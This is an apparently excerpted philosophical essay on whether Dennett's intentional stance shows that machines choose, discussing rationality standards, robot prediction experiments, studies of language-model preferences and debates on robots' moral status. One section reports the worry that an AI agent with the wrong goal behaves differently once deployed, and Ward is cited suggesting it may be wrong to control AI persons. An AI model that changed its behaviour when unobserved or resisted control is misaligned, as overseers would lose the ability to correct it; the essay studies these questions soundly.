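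Ranking systems by predictive accuracy alone would also put them in an odd order. In a comment under *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a reader points out that we say both thermostats and people "want" things, but nobody expects a thermostat to make long-term plans. The reader concludes that we take a different intentional stance towards each, and that the two stances make different predictions. The tiny model we use for a thermostat predicts its behaviour almost perfectly, while the much richer model we use for a person is often wrong. If we scored only the proportion of correct predictions, the thermostat would count as choosing more than the person does. This is a reason to keep Dennett's word "voluminously", so that the criterion also takes into account how many different things a model predicts.

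The defender can avoid the conflict between opponent and engineer by fixing the task and the rival method in advance. She could say that a system chooses if an intentional model helps ordinary people predict it in everyday life better than any other method they could use. The first machine would then choose and the second would not, whatever the engineer finds useful at work. We do something similar when we say that a shop is within walking distance. Everyone assumes a person in ordinary health with an ordinary amount of time, and given that assumption, whether the shop is near enough is a fact about its location.

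This makes the criterion definite enough to apply, but it also makes choosing depend partly on what people are like. Someone who wants to know whether a machine chooses, regardless of anyone's abilities, will think the defender has changed the subject. List avoids this problem because he treats usefulness only as evidence of choosing. Evidence can come in degrees even when the fact doesn't. For example, we can be 80% sure that a woman can drive, even though she either can or can't.

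Most uses of "choice" don't require a line between choosing and not choosing. A player can predict her opponent's next move, and a historian can explain why a general attacked, without deciding how much choosing is enough. We need a line when the two answers have different consequences. In tournament chess, a player has to move a piece of hers that she touches deliberately, but not one she brushes with her sleeve. The arbiter has to decide whether she chose to touch it, and can't rule that she partly chose to. An insurer has to decide whether a customer broke a window by accident or on purpose, and a bank has to decide whether a customer authorised a payment.

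People draw such lines for a purpose. The law, for example, makes someone an adult on a particular birthday, although nobody grows up overnight. The arbiter and the insurer are also asking about one act by a person who everyone agrees can choose. The question of whether a kind of machine chooses at all needs a yes-or-no answer only where some rule distinguishes things that choose from things that don't.

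### How rational a chooser has to be

Fixing the task and the rival still leaves the intentional model somewhat vague. Dennett's procedure assumes that a system is rational, so two people with different ideas of rationality could build different models from the same beliefs and goals. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011, first published 1981) argued that no standard of rationality would give Dennett what he needed.

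We predict and explain people without pretending that they are perfectly rational, which would mean believing everything that follows from their beliefs and never contradicting themselves. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich supposes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. Stich thinks that, for familiar mistakes, Dennett was wrong to hold that we doubt people's rationality only as a last resort.

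In another of his examples, an astronaut sets the controls incorrectly and sends his craft into a spin. He may have made a slip while calculating the setting by hand, or he may have forgotten to allow for a nearby asteroid that he knew about and could even see through the window. Both explanations are ordinary, but neither could be true of an ideally rational astronaut.

People's desires cause the same trouble. A man with a severe chocolate allergy knows that one taste will give him painful hives for a week, but after staring at a bar by the checkout for a minute, he buys it and eats it. A spider collector who hates hot weather spends his holiday in the Nevada desert looking for a specimen that has no value and that he doesn't even find pretty. It is hard to believe that he *ought* to want that spider, but anyone predicting where he will go on holiday needs to ascribe the desire to him. These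 cases matter for the usefulness criterion because buying the chocolate and going to Nevada are very clear examples of choices.

Stich distinguished two ways Dennett might respond. One, the hard line, keeps the ideal standard and plays down the difference between ideal agents and people. An argument for it is that natural selection favours true beliefs, so evolved creatures should mostly be rational. Stich replied that selection favours beliefs that help a creature survive, even if they are false. An animal that falls ill after one meal and has plenty of other things to eat may be safer treating every similar food as poisonous, even though many of the resulting beliefs will be false.

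A vague line allows the standard to be lowered. We could describe various imperfect agents, each with particular weaknesses of memory or reasoning, and find out by experiment which one best predicts a given person's behaviour. Stich preferred this approach, but Dennett had already seen a problem with it. He compared setting a permitted level of error to adding an Official Tolerance Rule to chess, under which a game would still be legal with up to *k* illegal moves, although nothing about chess determines what *k* should be.

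A critic of the usefulness criterion can pose a dilemma. If choosers have to be ideally rational, people don't choose. If choosers can fall short of ideal rationality, somebody has to say how far, because a generous enough interpreter could describe a light switch as an agent with many goals that forgets all but one of them.

Stich proposed dropping the ideal and comparing other people with ourselves. On his account, when we say that someone believes something, we are saying that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say it ourselves. He illustrated the difference this makes with two factory employees. Oscar, a safety engineer, had data that logically implied an explosion was likely, but nobody could have shown this until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months after the accident. Otto had memorised an instruction to order an evacuation if a red light flashed.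 He saw the light flash, but says it never occurred to him to order one.

Both men failed to draw a conclusion from what they believed. We readily accept Oscar's account of himself, because any of us would have failed in the same way. But we suspect that Otto had some hidden motive, or wasn't watching, because we can't imagine making his mistake. Stich concluded that ordinary talk of beliefs can easily describe people who are irrational in familiar ways, but not people whose patterns of thought are very strange.

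This is plausible as a description of how we talk about each other, but less attractive as a test of whether a machine chooses. A creature that always made Otto's mistake would find Otto easy to understand, so a machine's result would depend on how closely its mistakes resembled the tester's.

Dennett conceded less than Stich wanted. In a passage that Stich quotes, Dennett agreed that we don't deduce people's behaviour from concepts alone, and that we learn a great deal from experience about what people tend to believe and want. But he insisted that all this knowledge rests on a framework of norms about what a rational agent would do. We can also predict particular lapses, for instance that a chess player will forget about a knight once we have moved our queen. Dennett treated such predictions as loose generalisations about human weakness, and thought that making them rigorous would turn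 them into predictions from the design or physical stance.

Dennett also refused to define rationality. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, quotes his answer to the demand for a definition: "What then do I say rationality is? I don't say". He said only that it was neither logical consistency nor believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. This greatly weakens Oscar's case, since Oscar can be rational and still miss a consequence that nobody could have seen, but it leaves the standard for rationality undefined. The reply works well enough for people, because observers mostly agree about what it would be sensible for a person to do. They may not agree about an unfamiliar machine, and Datteri thinks that without a clearer account of rationality it is uncertain what the intentional stance predicts.

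Datteri himself proposes separating two things that Dennett combined, ascribing beliefs and desires to a system and assuming that it acts rationally on them. We can do either without the other. He imagines a robotic vacuum cleaner that turns towards the kitchen when its battery light comes on. An observer says that it wants to recharge and believes that its docking station is in the kitchen. This predicts nothing until she adds how the belief and the desire lead to movement. She could add that the cleaner does whatever is most rational, or she could use a rule that doesn't mention rationality: if the cleaner wants to recharge and believes that the station is in a certain room, it turns towards that room. Someone who thought that turning towards the station was stupid could still make correct predictions with this rule.

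The two models may give the same predictions for weeks and then different ones. If somebody leaves a bin in front of the station, an observer who assumes that the cleaner is rational may expect it to look for a way round, while an observer using the rule can predict only that it will turn towards the kitchen. Datteri suggests that people who use such rules may be taking a kind of design stance that Dennett never discussed, one that includes mental states. Conversely, the psychologist John Anderson proposed predicting behaviour by assuming that it is the best response to a system's surroundings, without claiming anything about what goes on in the system's mind. In this way, we can say that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room warm without saying that it desires anything.

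Datteri is interested in what people expect robots to do, but his distinction also matters for choice. An intentional model predicts what a system will do by comparing its options, while the rule about the docking station involves no comparison. If the rule predicts the cleaner's behaviour as well as the assumption of rationality does, it may be useful to ascribe beliefs to the cleaner, but it isn't useful to treat the cleaner as choosing. In a fair test, the intentional model therefore has to predict better than not only models without beliefs and goals but also models in which beliefs and goals trigger movements by rule.

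### Tests with robots

Many experiments test whether people describe robots in mental terms, which is different from testing whether such descriptions help them. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) used a questionnaire with 34 short photo stories about a robot called iCub. Participants moved a slider, scored from 0 to 100, between two descriptions of each story. In one story, iCub leans over while its human opponent at cards is looking away, and the two descriptions are that it was trying to cheat and that it was briefly unbalanced.

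Datteri objects that this measures only half of the intentional stance. A participant who says that iCub was trying to cheat hasn't told us whether she expects it to do so sensibly. Nor has anyone checked whether her description would help her predict its next move. He points to a 1995 experiment by Gergely and colleagues with twelve-month-old infants as a better design. Some infants watched a ball curve round an obstacle to reach a certain point. Others saw it take the same path with nothing in the way. Then both groups saw the ball travel with no obstacle. The infants who had seen it avoid an obstacle were more surprised when it curved again than when it went straight, although they had never seen it go straight. They seem to have expected the ball to take the shortest route available, so the experiment tests whether infants assume the ball is rational as well as whether they ascribe a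 goal to it.

Thellman and Ziemke complained in 2019 that the usefulness of the intentional stance towards robots "remains largely unassessed". They argued that a proper test has to record people's predictions and show that these come from particular mental states people ascribe to the robot. They recommended tasks in which a robot believes something the participant knows to be false, so that a prediction based on the robot's belief differs from one based on the facts.

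In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) ran such a test with 155 people. Participants watched videos of a humanoid robot with two baskets in front of it, one containing a ball. Someone drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the other basket. The robot then had to point to the ball. An eye tracker recorded whether participants looked at the robot's left or right arm before it moved, which showed where they expected it to point.

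When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people who looked at either arm expected the robot to point to the wrong basket, as a person would. When the curtain was transparent, 4 of 10 expected this, so participants were almost evenly divided about whether the robot could see through it.

The experimenters then made the robot behave unexpectedly. One group saw a robot that could apparently see through the opaque curtain, and another saw one that apparently couldn't see through the transparent curtain. Each group watched five trials. Only some participants looked at an arm in each trial, and the proportions of them who predicted correctly were as follows.

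| Trial | Participants who made a prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 26% |
| 2 | 22 | 64% |
| 3 | 26 | 73% |
| 4 | 20 | 75% |
| 5 | 26 | 69% |

Guessing between the two arms would be right half the time, and participants did worse than that at first because they assumed the robot had human eyesight. After a single trial, most of them were right. In the last experiment, one group instead read a description of what the robot could and couldn't perceive. That group got 63% of its predictions right, compared with 44% for a group without the description, but there were so few predictions that the difference could easily be due to chance.

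Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people can gradually tune in to a robot's way of perceiving things. Their results fit this explanation, but none of the four experiments compared the intentional model with a non-intentional alternative, though a very simple one was available. The ball changed sides in every trial, so the robot's pointing arm changed too. Anyone who expected the robot to switch arms each time would have been right in every trial after the first, without thinking about what it could see. We don't know whether participants used this rule. Experimenters could find out by moving the ball in an irregular order or leaving it where it was in some trials.

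The robot in the videos also had no working vision. The experimenters had staged everything it seemed to notice, so even perfect predictions would have shown only that the performance was consistent.

*Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind* describes a non-intentional predictor. A small robot always moved towards the nearest green circle it could see, and an obstacle sometimes hid the nearest circle from it. A neural network learned from 600 pairs of pictures, which the researchers expanded to 6,000, to produce an image of what the robot would do. The researchers didn't give it the concept of seeing or wanting. Its images were correct for some scenes and wrong or blurry for others. A person can predict the same robot by saying that it wants the nearest green circle and doesn't know about the hidden one. This intentional model takes one sentence and no training pictures, so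 it is far more economical than the network. It is no more economical than the rule that the researchers programmed into the robot, which also takes one sentence and no training pictures.

### Preferences in language models

*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the intentional stance is more useful than the other two stances to someone using a language model. Knowing that the model consists of layers of artificial neurons running on graphics cards barely helps a user write a request. Treating it as someone who knows certain things and is trying to answer helps her much more. A commenter objects that language models still have what Dennett and the philosopher Donald Davidson would call "shocking gaps" in their understanding, as when they invent facts, and that predictions from the intentional stance fail in such cases. Neither the piece nor the commenter gives figures.

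In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed them in pairs to 23 language models. They asked each model which state it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented pairs in both orders and combined the answers.

They then tried to explain each model's answers with a single scale of preferences. On this scale, the utility of an outcome varies a little from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

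P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the mean for the parrot is 0.8 higher than the mean for some other outcome, and both variances are 0.5, the probability of choosing the parrot is Φ(0.8), or about 79%.

A scale like this can fit well only if the preferences are coherent. A model that prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday and a holiday to a parrot has circular preferences, which no set of numbers can represent. A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a circle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers about any three outcomes are circular. For the largest models, Mazeika and colleagues found circles less than 1% of the time. Larger models also gave more decisive answers, and the scale represented their preferences better. The researchers conclude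 that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

The circles rule out coin tossing as a rival explanation. The decisive answers count against another, that the model always says "A". Such a model would seem exactly indifferent about everything when researchers average over both orders of the options, although the rule "it says A" would predict all its answers.

But coherence doesn't rule out every non-intentional explanation. If we compared 500 stones in pairs on a good set of scales and called the heavier stone the preferred one, the preferences would never be circular. A language model might likewise score each description by how favourably people usually write about such things, and pick the one with the higher score. We could predict its answers from the scores without supposing that it wanted anything to happen. A defender might say that preferring something just means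 having such a score and acting on it. However, the models in this experiment only stated which outcomes they preferred, and didn't have to do anything to bring them about.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined how much a language model's stated values depend on how someone asks about them. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had already answered. They kept the meaning of each question and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the answers or by having the model reply with a number instead of words.

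On a scale from 0 to 1, the countries' answers had a standard deviation of 0.114. Each question had four possible answers, spaced a third of the scale apart, so a shift of 0.114 is roughly equivalent to moving one answer in three by a single step. Changes of format often shifted the models' answers by more than this. Reversing the order of the options might therefore change one model's answers more, on average, than a Nigerian respondent's answers differ from a Japanese respondent's.

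Khan and colleagues also looked for values that models reveal without stating them. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of a set of job applicants' cover letters in two opposite styles, such as individualist and collectivist. The models then expressed preferences within 600 such pairs, in several formats. The researchers found these preferences unstable too.

We can use the spread between countries to judge whether a shift is large, but it isn't a rival model of the answers. To compare an intentional model with a non-intentional one, somebody would have to fit one model that uses only values and another that uses only the format, and see which predicts more of the answers. The large effects of format show that a model based on values alone leaves out something important, but they don't show that values make no difference.

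Khan and colleagues also report that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues do not replicate when a language model may answer that it is indifferent. This weakens the claim that the models have strong preferences, but it doesn't make the forced answers meaningless. A diner who doesn't care what she eats may still say "soup" every time a waiter insists on an answer. An observer can use that to predict what she will tell insistent waiters, but he would be wrong to expect her to cross the street for soup. Developers have since replaced the models that Khan and colleagues tested, so the size of these effects may be different in current models.

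### Success in new situations

An intentional model that beat every rival on the cases examined so far might still fail on the next one. A reader of jbkjr's essay on the intentional stance raised this objection in a discussion about the dangers of AI. Many people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe argue that a system will behave differently once people put it to use, because it is an agent with the wrong goal. But suppose that being an agent just means behaving in ways that the intentional stance reliably predicts. We have observed the system only in circumstances that didn't involve human extinction. The reader asks why we should expect the intentional model to keep working in circumstances that do, and says that an answer would have to come from something else, such as the system's mechanism or evidence about how training shapes such systems.

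The objection applies to harmless systems as well. Khan and colleagues tested whether a language model's values on a few cultural dimensions indicate its values on others. The groupings they got from a limited set of dimensions were close to random and depended heavily on which dimensions they included. Someone who built an intentional model of a language model from its answers about, say, individualism would have little reason to trust that intentional model's predictions about attitudes to authority.

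In reply, jbkjr said that we can require an intentional model to fit the cases we have already seen and also to predict the system correctly in kinds of situation that we didn't use to build the model. To find such a model, we would look for one that reflects the causes of the system's behaviour as closely as possible, and we would have to make assumptions about how the system works inside. But jbkjr thinks these assumptions explain why an intentional model will continue to succeed, and don't replace it as an account of what we mean by "agent".

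The reply is right that a defender of the usefulness criterion can include new situations in what she means by "useful", and Dennett's requirement of many predictions in many situations already suggests this. But then past successes are not enough for her to conclude that a system chooses, since she also needs grounds for thinking that they will continue. With people, she has thousands of years of experience in varied circumstances, and she knows that the next person will have much the same kind of brain as the last. With a new machine, she may have only a few months of records from a narrow range of tasks. Someone who had watched the wasp *Sphex* only when nobody interfered would have predicted its behaviour very well by supposing that it wanted to get the cricket safely into the burrow. To discover that this model fails, he would have had to study the wasp's nervous system or move the cricket.

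## Whether a useful model of choice settles how a system should be treated

If an intentional model of a machine is more useful than every rival model, in both new and familiar situations, the usefulness criterion allows us to say that the machine chooses. We still don't know whether it makes sense to blame the machine when it chooses badly, or whether we could wrong it by switching it off.

### Predicting people and resenting them

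A confidence trickster works out what his victim believes, what she wants, and what she will do if he tells her that her savings are in danger. He takes the intentional stance towards her, and may do so better than most of her friends. But if she refuses to hand over the money, he treats her refusal as a practical problem and does not feel hurt by it.

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson described what is missing here. People feel resentment, gratitude and forgiveness in their ordinary dealings with each other. Strawson called these participant attitudes because we have them when we take part in a relationship, and he thought they respond to the good or ill will that others show us. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, gives the example of a passenger on a crowded bus who steps on your toe. You might understandably be angry with him, but if you learn that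 somebody pushed him, you have no reason to resent him, even though your toe hurts just as much.

Strawson contrasted participant attitudes with the objective attitude, which regards a person as something to manage, treat or train. Excusing someone doesn't always mean adopting it. We excuse the passenger on the bus because he had an accident, but we still treat him as a participant. An Open University course on Strawson also distinguishes generally responsible people who were not themselves when they acted from people, such as children and addicts, who are not fully responsible because of who or how they are. Strawson thought the objective attitude appropriate towards children and addicts. Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add people with serious mental illnesses, and explain that we stop resenting them because we don't think their actions show a lack of good will. The objective attitude affects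 more than blame. Strawson wrote that if we take a wholly objective attitude to someone, we can fight him but not quarrel with him, and negotiate with him but not reason with him.

In 1971 Dennett described a similar change, in which we find a person so hard to predict as a rational agent that we give up the intentional stance and look for patterns in their responses. His example is an asylum attendant manipulating a patient who obsessively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests. Dennett found this "radically unlike normal interpersonal relations". Here the attendant drops both the intentional stance and the participant attitude, but a person can take either one without the other. The trickster takes the intentional stance without the participant attitude. Conversely, a driver who swears at her car for not starting resents it, though no intentional model would help her predict what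 it does.

Strawson also denied that determinism gives us a reason to take the objective attitude towards everybody. Determinism doesn't imply that everything people do is an accident, or that everyone is immature or ill, and these are our usual reasons for not resenting someone.

### Dennett's personal stance

Dennett was already separating prediction from morality in 1971, when he said that we successfully treat chess computers as intentional systems whatever their "position or lack of position in the community of moral agents". He added that we can switch between stances without inhumanity, so a player who stops asking what the machine wants and opens it with a screwdriver does not wrong it.

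Dennett left the moral question to *Mechanism and Responsibility*, where he introduced a fourth stance, the personal stance. Taking this stance towards something means treating it as a person, which involves ascribing beliefs and goals to it and also making a moral commitment to it that the trickster does not make.

In *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett discussed an idea he shared with Strawson and several other philosophers, that treating something as a person is to some extent what makes it one. We don't first establish that it is a person and then treat it that way. If nothing else mattered, slave owners could have made their slaves less than persons just by refusing to treat them as persons. But Dennett also discussed a condition on the thing itself, that it must be able to reciprocate.

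Reciprocity, too, depends on which mental states it is useful to ascribe to something. The philosopher David Wilson explains that, for Dennett, reciprocity requires beliefs about beliefs, and the relevant kind of consciousness requires desires about one's own desires. Wilson argues that Dennett must apply the same pragmatic test to these states as to simpler ones, and that he explicitly does. Ward repeats Dennett's example of a dog that scratches at the door, waits for its owner to get up, and jumps into his chair. We have reason to ascribe a belief about beliefs to the dog if we can predict its behaviour better by supposing that it wanted its owner to think it wanted to go out.

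Ward holds that a useful intentional model of a system shows only that the system has agency. A person must also have self-awareness and theory of mind, the capacity to ascribe mental states to others. In early 2025, he found the evidence about language models mixed. They did better than people on some tests of theory of mind, but their performance was very sensitive to the wording of the questions. He knew of no study that had tested whether a model can reflect on its own goals and change itself. Ward thinks that if AI systems are persons, it may be wrong to try to control them.

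Using an intentional model to predict someone doesn't involve any moral commitment, however many levels of belief the model contains. A trickster, for example, needs to know what his victim believes about his own beliefs. Dennett's personal stance therefore requires a reason for moral commitment as well as a successful model.

### Input-output functions and moral weight

In the LessWrong thread about switches and search engines, Ishaan wanted a moral theory that did not depend on how a creature works inside. Ishaan also thought that nobody had defined suffering rigorously enough, so people who argued about it would talk past each other. The argument went roughly as follows:

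1. Suppose we meet aliens that work in a completely unfamiliar way, but whose actions show preferences and who trade with us and return favours. Our morality should extend to them.
2. Suppose a machine wants only to make paperclips. When somebody destroys a paperclip, the machine makes a sad face and runs an algorithm similar to human distress. This does not matter morally as human distress does.
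3. So an inner process like ours is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral weight.
4. Therefore morality must depend on input-output functions, and not on what happens in between.

Wildeford rejected the second step. He cared about anything that could have feelings and experiences, and if the paperclip machine suffered, he saw no reason to ignore its suffering. He associated suffering with nerves that detect damage, a central nervous system, the body's own opioids, and pain behaviour that painkillers affect. Ishaan objected that all of these belong to life that evolved on Earth, so we can't use them to judge agents in general.

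Ishaan then imagined replacing a human brain with a search algorithm that finds whatever movements best satisfy the original person's preferences. Ishaan considered the result a person, though not necessarily the same one, whose preferences matter as much as any human's. It might want to keep its arms, or not want anyone to read its diary. But if someone ignored these wishes, it might show signs of pain only if that was useful. One reader found Ishaan's intuition very surprising. Wildeford said that the example pushed him towards the view that a creature's well-being consists in having its preferences satisfied.

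The example doesn't support Ishaan's conclusion about input-output functions, because a person who cries out in pain and an algorithm that stays silent have different input-output functions. They share only their preferences, and Ishaan didn't think all preferences count. Wildeford suggested that Ishaan was weighing preferences by their complexity, but Ishaan replied that their content mattered instead. Ishaan tentatively proposed a class of beings who would, on reflection, care about one another. Dogs, dolphins and elephants that help other species probably belong to this class, but bees that help only their own colony and a machine that cares only about paperclips don't.

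This distinction doesn't depend on how useful a model is for prediction. The paperclip machine would be very easy to predict from the intentional stance, since we could expect it to do whatever produced the most paperclips. Ishaan said that modelling a search algorithm as an agent is useful and modelling a light switch as one is a waste of time. He added that using either model doesn't oblige us to respect the system's preferences.

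Basing moral weight on the content of preferences also raises the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out. A model in which the algorithm wants to keep its arms predicts the same behaviour as one in which it wants to lose them but always acts against its wishes, so we can't determine from the input-output function alone which preference to respect.

### The case for judging robots by their behaviour

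In October 2017, Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a robot with a humanlike face and voice. Sarah Porter, founder of the World AI Summit conference, responded by joking that she was putting her smartphone in a dress, calling it Isobel and teaching it to walk. The joke suggests that moral status requires something to be going on inside a system, and that acting like a person is not enough.

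John Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), rejected this view. He took no position on whether any existing robot had moral status, but proposed a way to decide, which he called ethical behaviourism. Something has moral status if there are moral limits on how we may treat it, and significant moral status if those limits are strict. His argument has two premises:

1. If a robot is roughly equivalent in its behaviour to something that people widely agree has significant moral status, then it is right to give the robot the same status.
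2. Robots can be roughly equivalent in their behaviour to such things.
3. Therefore it can be right to give robots significant moral status.

"Roughly equivalent" means the robot consistently behaves like the being it is compared with in the relevant ways. If we think mistreating dogs is wrong because they can feel pain, and a robot consistently behaves as if it were in pain, then we should give the robot the same moral status as a dog. It might then be wrong to damage the robot, erase its memories or switch it off without a very good reason.

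Danaher defends the first premise with an argument about evidence. He accepts that moral status may ultimately depend on sentience, the capacity to have feelings. But nobody can observe another creature's sentience directly, so we have to infer it from behaviour. If certain behaviour is good enough evidence in people and animals, consistency requires us either to accept it as evidence in robots or to stop relying on it for people and animals too.

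Danaher applies this to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that look and act like people but have no conscious experiences. He thinks we should treat a zombie as we would anyone else. A reviewer asked what we should do if we confirmed that something was a zombie, and Danaher replied that no evidence could confirm this.

Danaher also thinks that learning what something is made of should not change our minds. He imagines someone who discovers that her loving husband of twenty years is an alien with a silicon-based biology. It would be remarkably cruel of her to decide that he no longer mattered morally. The fact that people own robots doesn't matter either, since people once owned other people.

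Robots may still deceive us, but Danaher thinks we discover deception by observing more behaviour. If a friend limps into your office complaining about his leg and you see him running and jumping the next day, you have good reason to think he was pretending. You have no such reason if he limps everywhere and complains to everyone.

Ethical behaviourism differs from the usefulness criterion because a robot can behave like a dog whether or not an intentional model helps anyone predict it. Danaher also treats behaviour as evidence of moral status rather than as what constitutes it. This position resembles List's view of agency.

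### The robot dog

Jilles Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, replied that behaviour is not our only evidence. He pointed out that we may abuse robots if we wrongly deny them moral status, but that wrongly granting it may lead us to neglect people for the sake of machines, or even risk our lives to save a robot.

When somebody kicks a dog and it screams and shrinks away, the best explanation is that it feels pain. Smids imagines a robot dog that behaves the same way. It might scream because it feels pain, or because its designers made it simulate a dog's reaction to a kick. Smids thinks simulation is by far the better explanation, because nobody knows how to build a robot that feels pain, and even if someone did, adding pain would complicate the design without improving the robot's outward behaviour.

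We can express his point in probabilities. Suppose we think it 50% likely that an animal feels pain. A kick would make it scream with probability 0.9 if it felt pain, and with probability 0.01 if it didn't. A scream is therefore 90 times more likely if the animal feels pain, so hearing one should raise our confidence to about 99%. But if engineers have designed a robot to scream when kicked, it may do so with probability 0.9 whether or not it feels pain. If we also started at 50% for the robot, its scream would leave our confidence that it feels pain at 50%, even if it sounded exactly like the animal's.

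Smids adds that what the robot is made of should affect our confidence that it is conscious, even before we hear it scream. Dogs share an evolutionary ancestry with us and have similar nerves and brains. The robot dog has neither, so we should probably start well below 50%. Smids argues that we know biological brains can support consciousness but don't yet know whether silicon can.

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller made an earlier version of the argument about design, applied to robot lovers. Danaher replied that parents may one day use genetic engineering to design their children, and that those children should not lose moral status because of it. But Smids points out that he and Hauskeller need only say that knowing how engineers designed this robot gives us another explanation of its behaviour. They don't have to claim that nothing designed can have moral status.

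Smids's argument is strongest when the designers wrote the scream into the program. If they instead trained a system without understanding how it produces its behaviour, we can't infer from their wanting it to scream whether pain is one of the causes. Evolution also favoured animals that react to injury, which is no reason to think they feel nothing. Smids allows that it may be impossible to build a machine that acts exactly as if it were self-aware but isn't. But a program trained to imitate human writing might complain of pain simply because people do, so its complaints would be weak evidence, however convincing they sounded.

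Smids also objected to Danaher's claim that we can remain neutral about what moral status depends on. He imagined a robot that looks for food like a hamster, roars like a lion when somebody hits it, and wags its tail like a dog. No animal behaves like this, so we have nothing to compare it with. But if the robot dog feels pain, this robot presumably does too, because it processes information in the same way. Smids concluded that we have to decide which property matters before we can tell which behaviour is relevant. If sentience matters, for example, a robot's reaction to injury is relevant but its inability to sweat is not.

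### Danaher's reply

In *What Matters for Moral Status* (2021), Danaher conceded that he could not be strictly neutral about which property moral status depends on. But he thought that it made little difference which mental property this was, because behaviour would be evidence for any of them. He answered the point about design only in general terms, saying that other kinds of evidence are less reliable than behaviour and so don't override it.

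Danaher defended this claim at more length against the philosopher Henry Shevlin, who wanted to compare cognitive capacities as well as behaviour. Shevlin imagines, for example, a deep-sea slug that reacts to injury much as more complex animals do, but through mechanisms in its skin and without a central nervous system. Danaher agrees that most people would hesitate to think the slug matters morally, but asks whether they would be justified. Some people with congenital hydrocephalus lack brain structures that most people have, yet behave fairly normally, and he would not disregard their moral status.

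Danaher also argues that evidence about the brain depends on evidence about behaviour. Scientists learned what the parts of the brain do by observing, for instance, how injuries to them changed what people did. So he concludes that "It's behaviour all the way down". He admits this is puzzling, because we also need assumptions about minds to interpret behaviour. He suspects people originally got those assumptions from their own experience.

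Even if we learned to interpret brains by observing behaviour, evidence about the brain can outweigh behaviour in a particular case. People could first check thermometers against their own sense of hot and cold, yet someone with a fever who feels cold should trust the thermometer. If we ignored what happens inside Block's tape machine and judged it only by its remarks, we would have to give it the same moral status as the woman it imitates. Danaher could avoid this conclusion because he counts brain activity as behaviour in a broad sense, and could presumably count the search through the tape too. But he would then have to let what happens inside a system override what it does and says, which he resists in the case of the slug.

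A later paper, *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, examines ethical behaviourism and ethical relationism as the two most promising versions of what it calls minimalism. Ethical relationism bases moral status on our relations with a thing. It therefore has something in common with the idea that treating something as a person helps to make it one, and its defenders have to explain why slaves were persons even when their owners denied it.

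### Choosing without feeling, and feeling without choosing

Danaher and Smids disagree about how to tell whether we could wrong a robot, which is a different question from whether we could blame one. List holds that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. A judge deciding whether someone is responsible for a death distinguishes a planned killing from harm caused by a sleepwalker, who List thinks did not exercise free will. But responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought, which he says other animals largely lack. He thinks great apes plausibly have free will, so on his view a chimpanzee that takes another's food may have chosen to take it without being guilty of theft.

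List also denies that free will requires consciousness. An outside observer can investigate whether a system has goals, options and control over its actions, whereas consciousness concerns what it is like to be the system. A philosophical zombie, which behaves like a person but has no experiences, could therefore have free will. List also imagines a passive "experience machine" that has experiences but never chooses or controls anything. He accepts that consciousness and free will may occur together in humans and other complex animals. He prefers a definition of agency that doesn't assume consciousness is required, though some philosophers think it is.

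The moral views in the LessWrong thread lead to different conclusions about his two imaginary cases. If suffering is what counts, as Wildeford said, then we could wrong the passive machine by making its experiences painful, but could not wrong the zombie by hurting it. If preferences count even when no one feels their frustration, we could wrong the zombie too.

### From usefulness to treatment

The usefulness criterion supports some practical conclusions about how to deal with a system. If an intentional model predicts a system well, we can expect to influence the system by changing what it believes or what it stands to gain. It may then make sense to give it information or offer it a bargain, whereas we can only press or repair a light switch.

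If we also accept List's claim that responsibility requires free will, we have a reason not to blame systems that an intentional model doesn't help explain. But this is no reason to think we can't wrong them, since a newborn baby can suffer even though it makes few choices, if any.

A system that meets the criterion may deserve blame or moral consideration, but each of these conclusions needs a further premise.

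| Conclusion | Further premise |
|---|---|
| We may blame the system | It has the capacity for moral thought that responsibility requires |
| We wrong it if we cause it pain | It can suffer |
| We should give weight to its preferences | Preferences with that content matter morally |
| It has the same moral status as a dog | It shares whatever gives dogs their status, and we have good enough evidence of this |

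We may have to act before we know whether these premises are true. Even a small chance that a robot dog feels pain is a reason not to kick it for fun, though not a reason to risk a life to save it.

Someone who used the criterion as a moral test without such a premise might have to say that Nozick's Martians, who can predict us without intentional models, would do nothing wrong if they treated us as we treat thermostats. Dennett's reply to Nozick would give the Martians a reason to accept that we choose. But to persuade them not to hurt us, we would also have to convince them that our suffering or our preferences matter.
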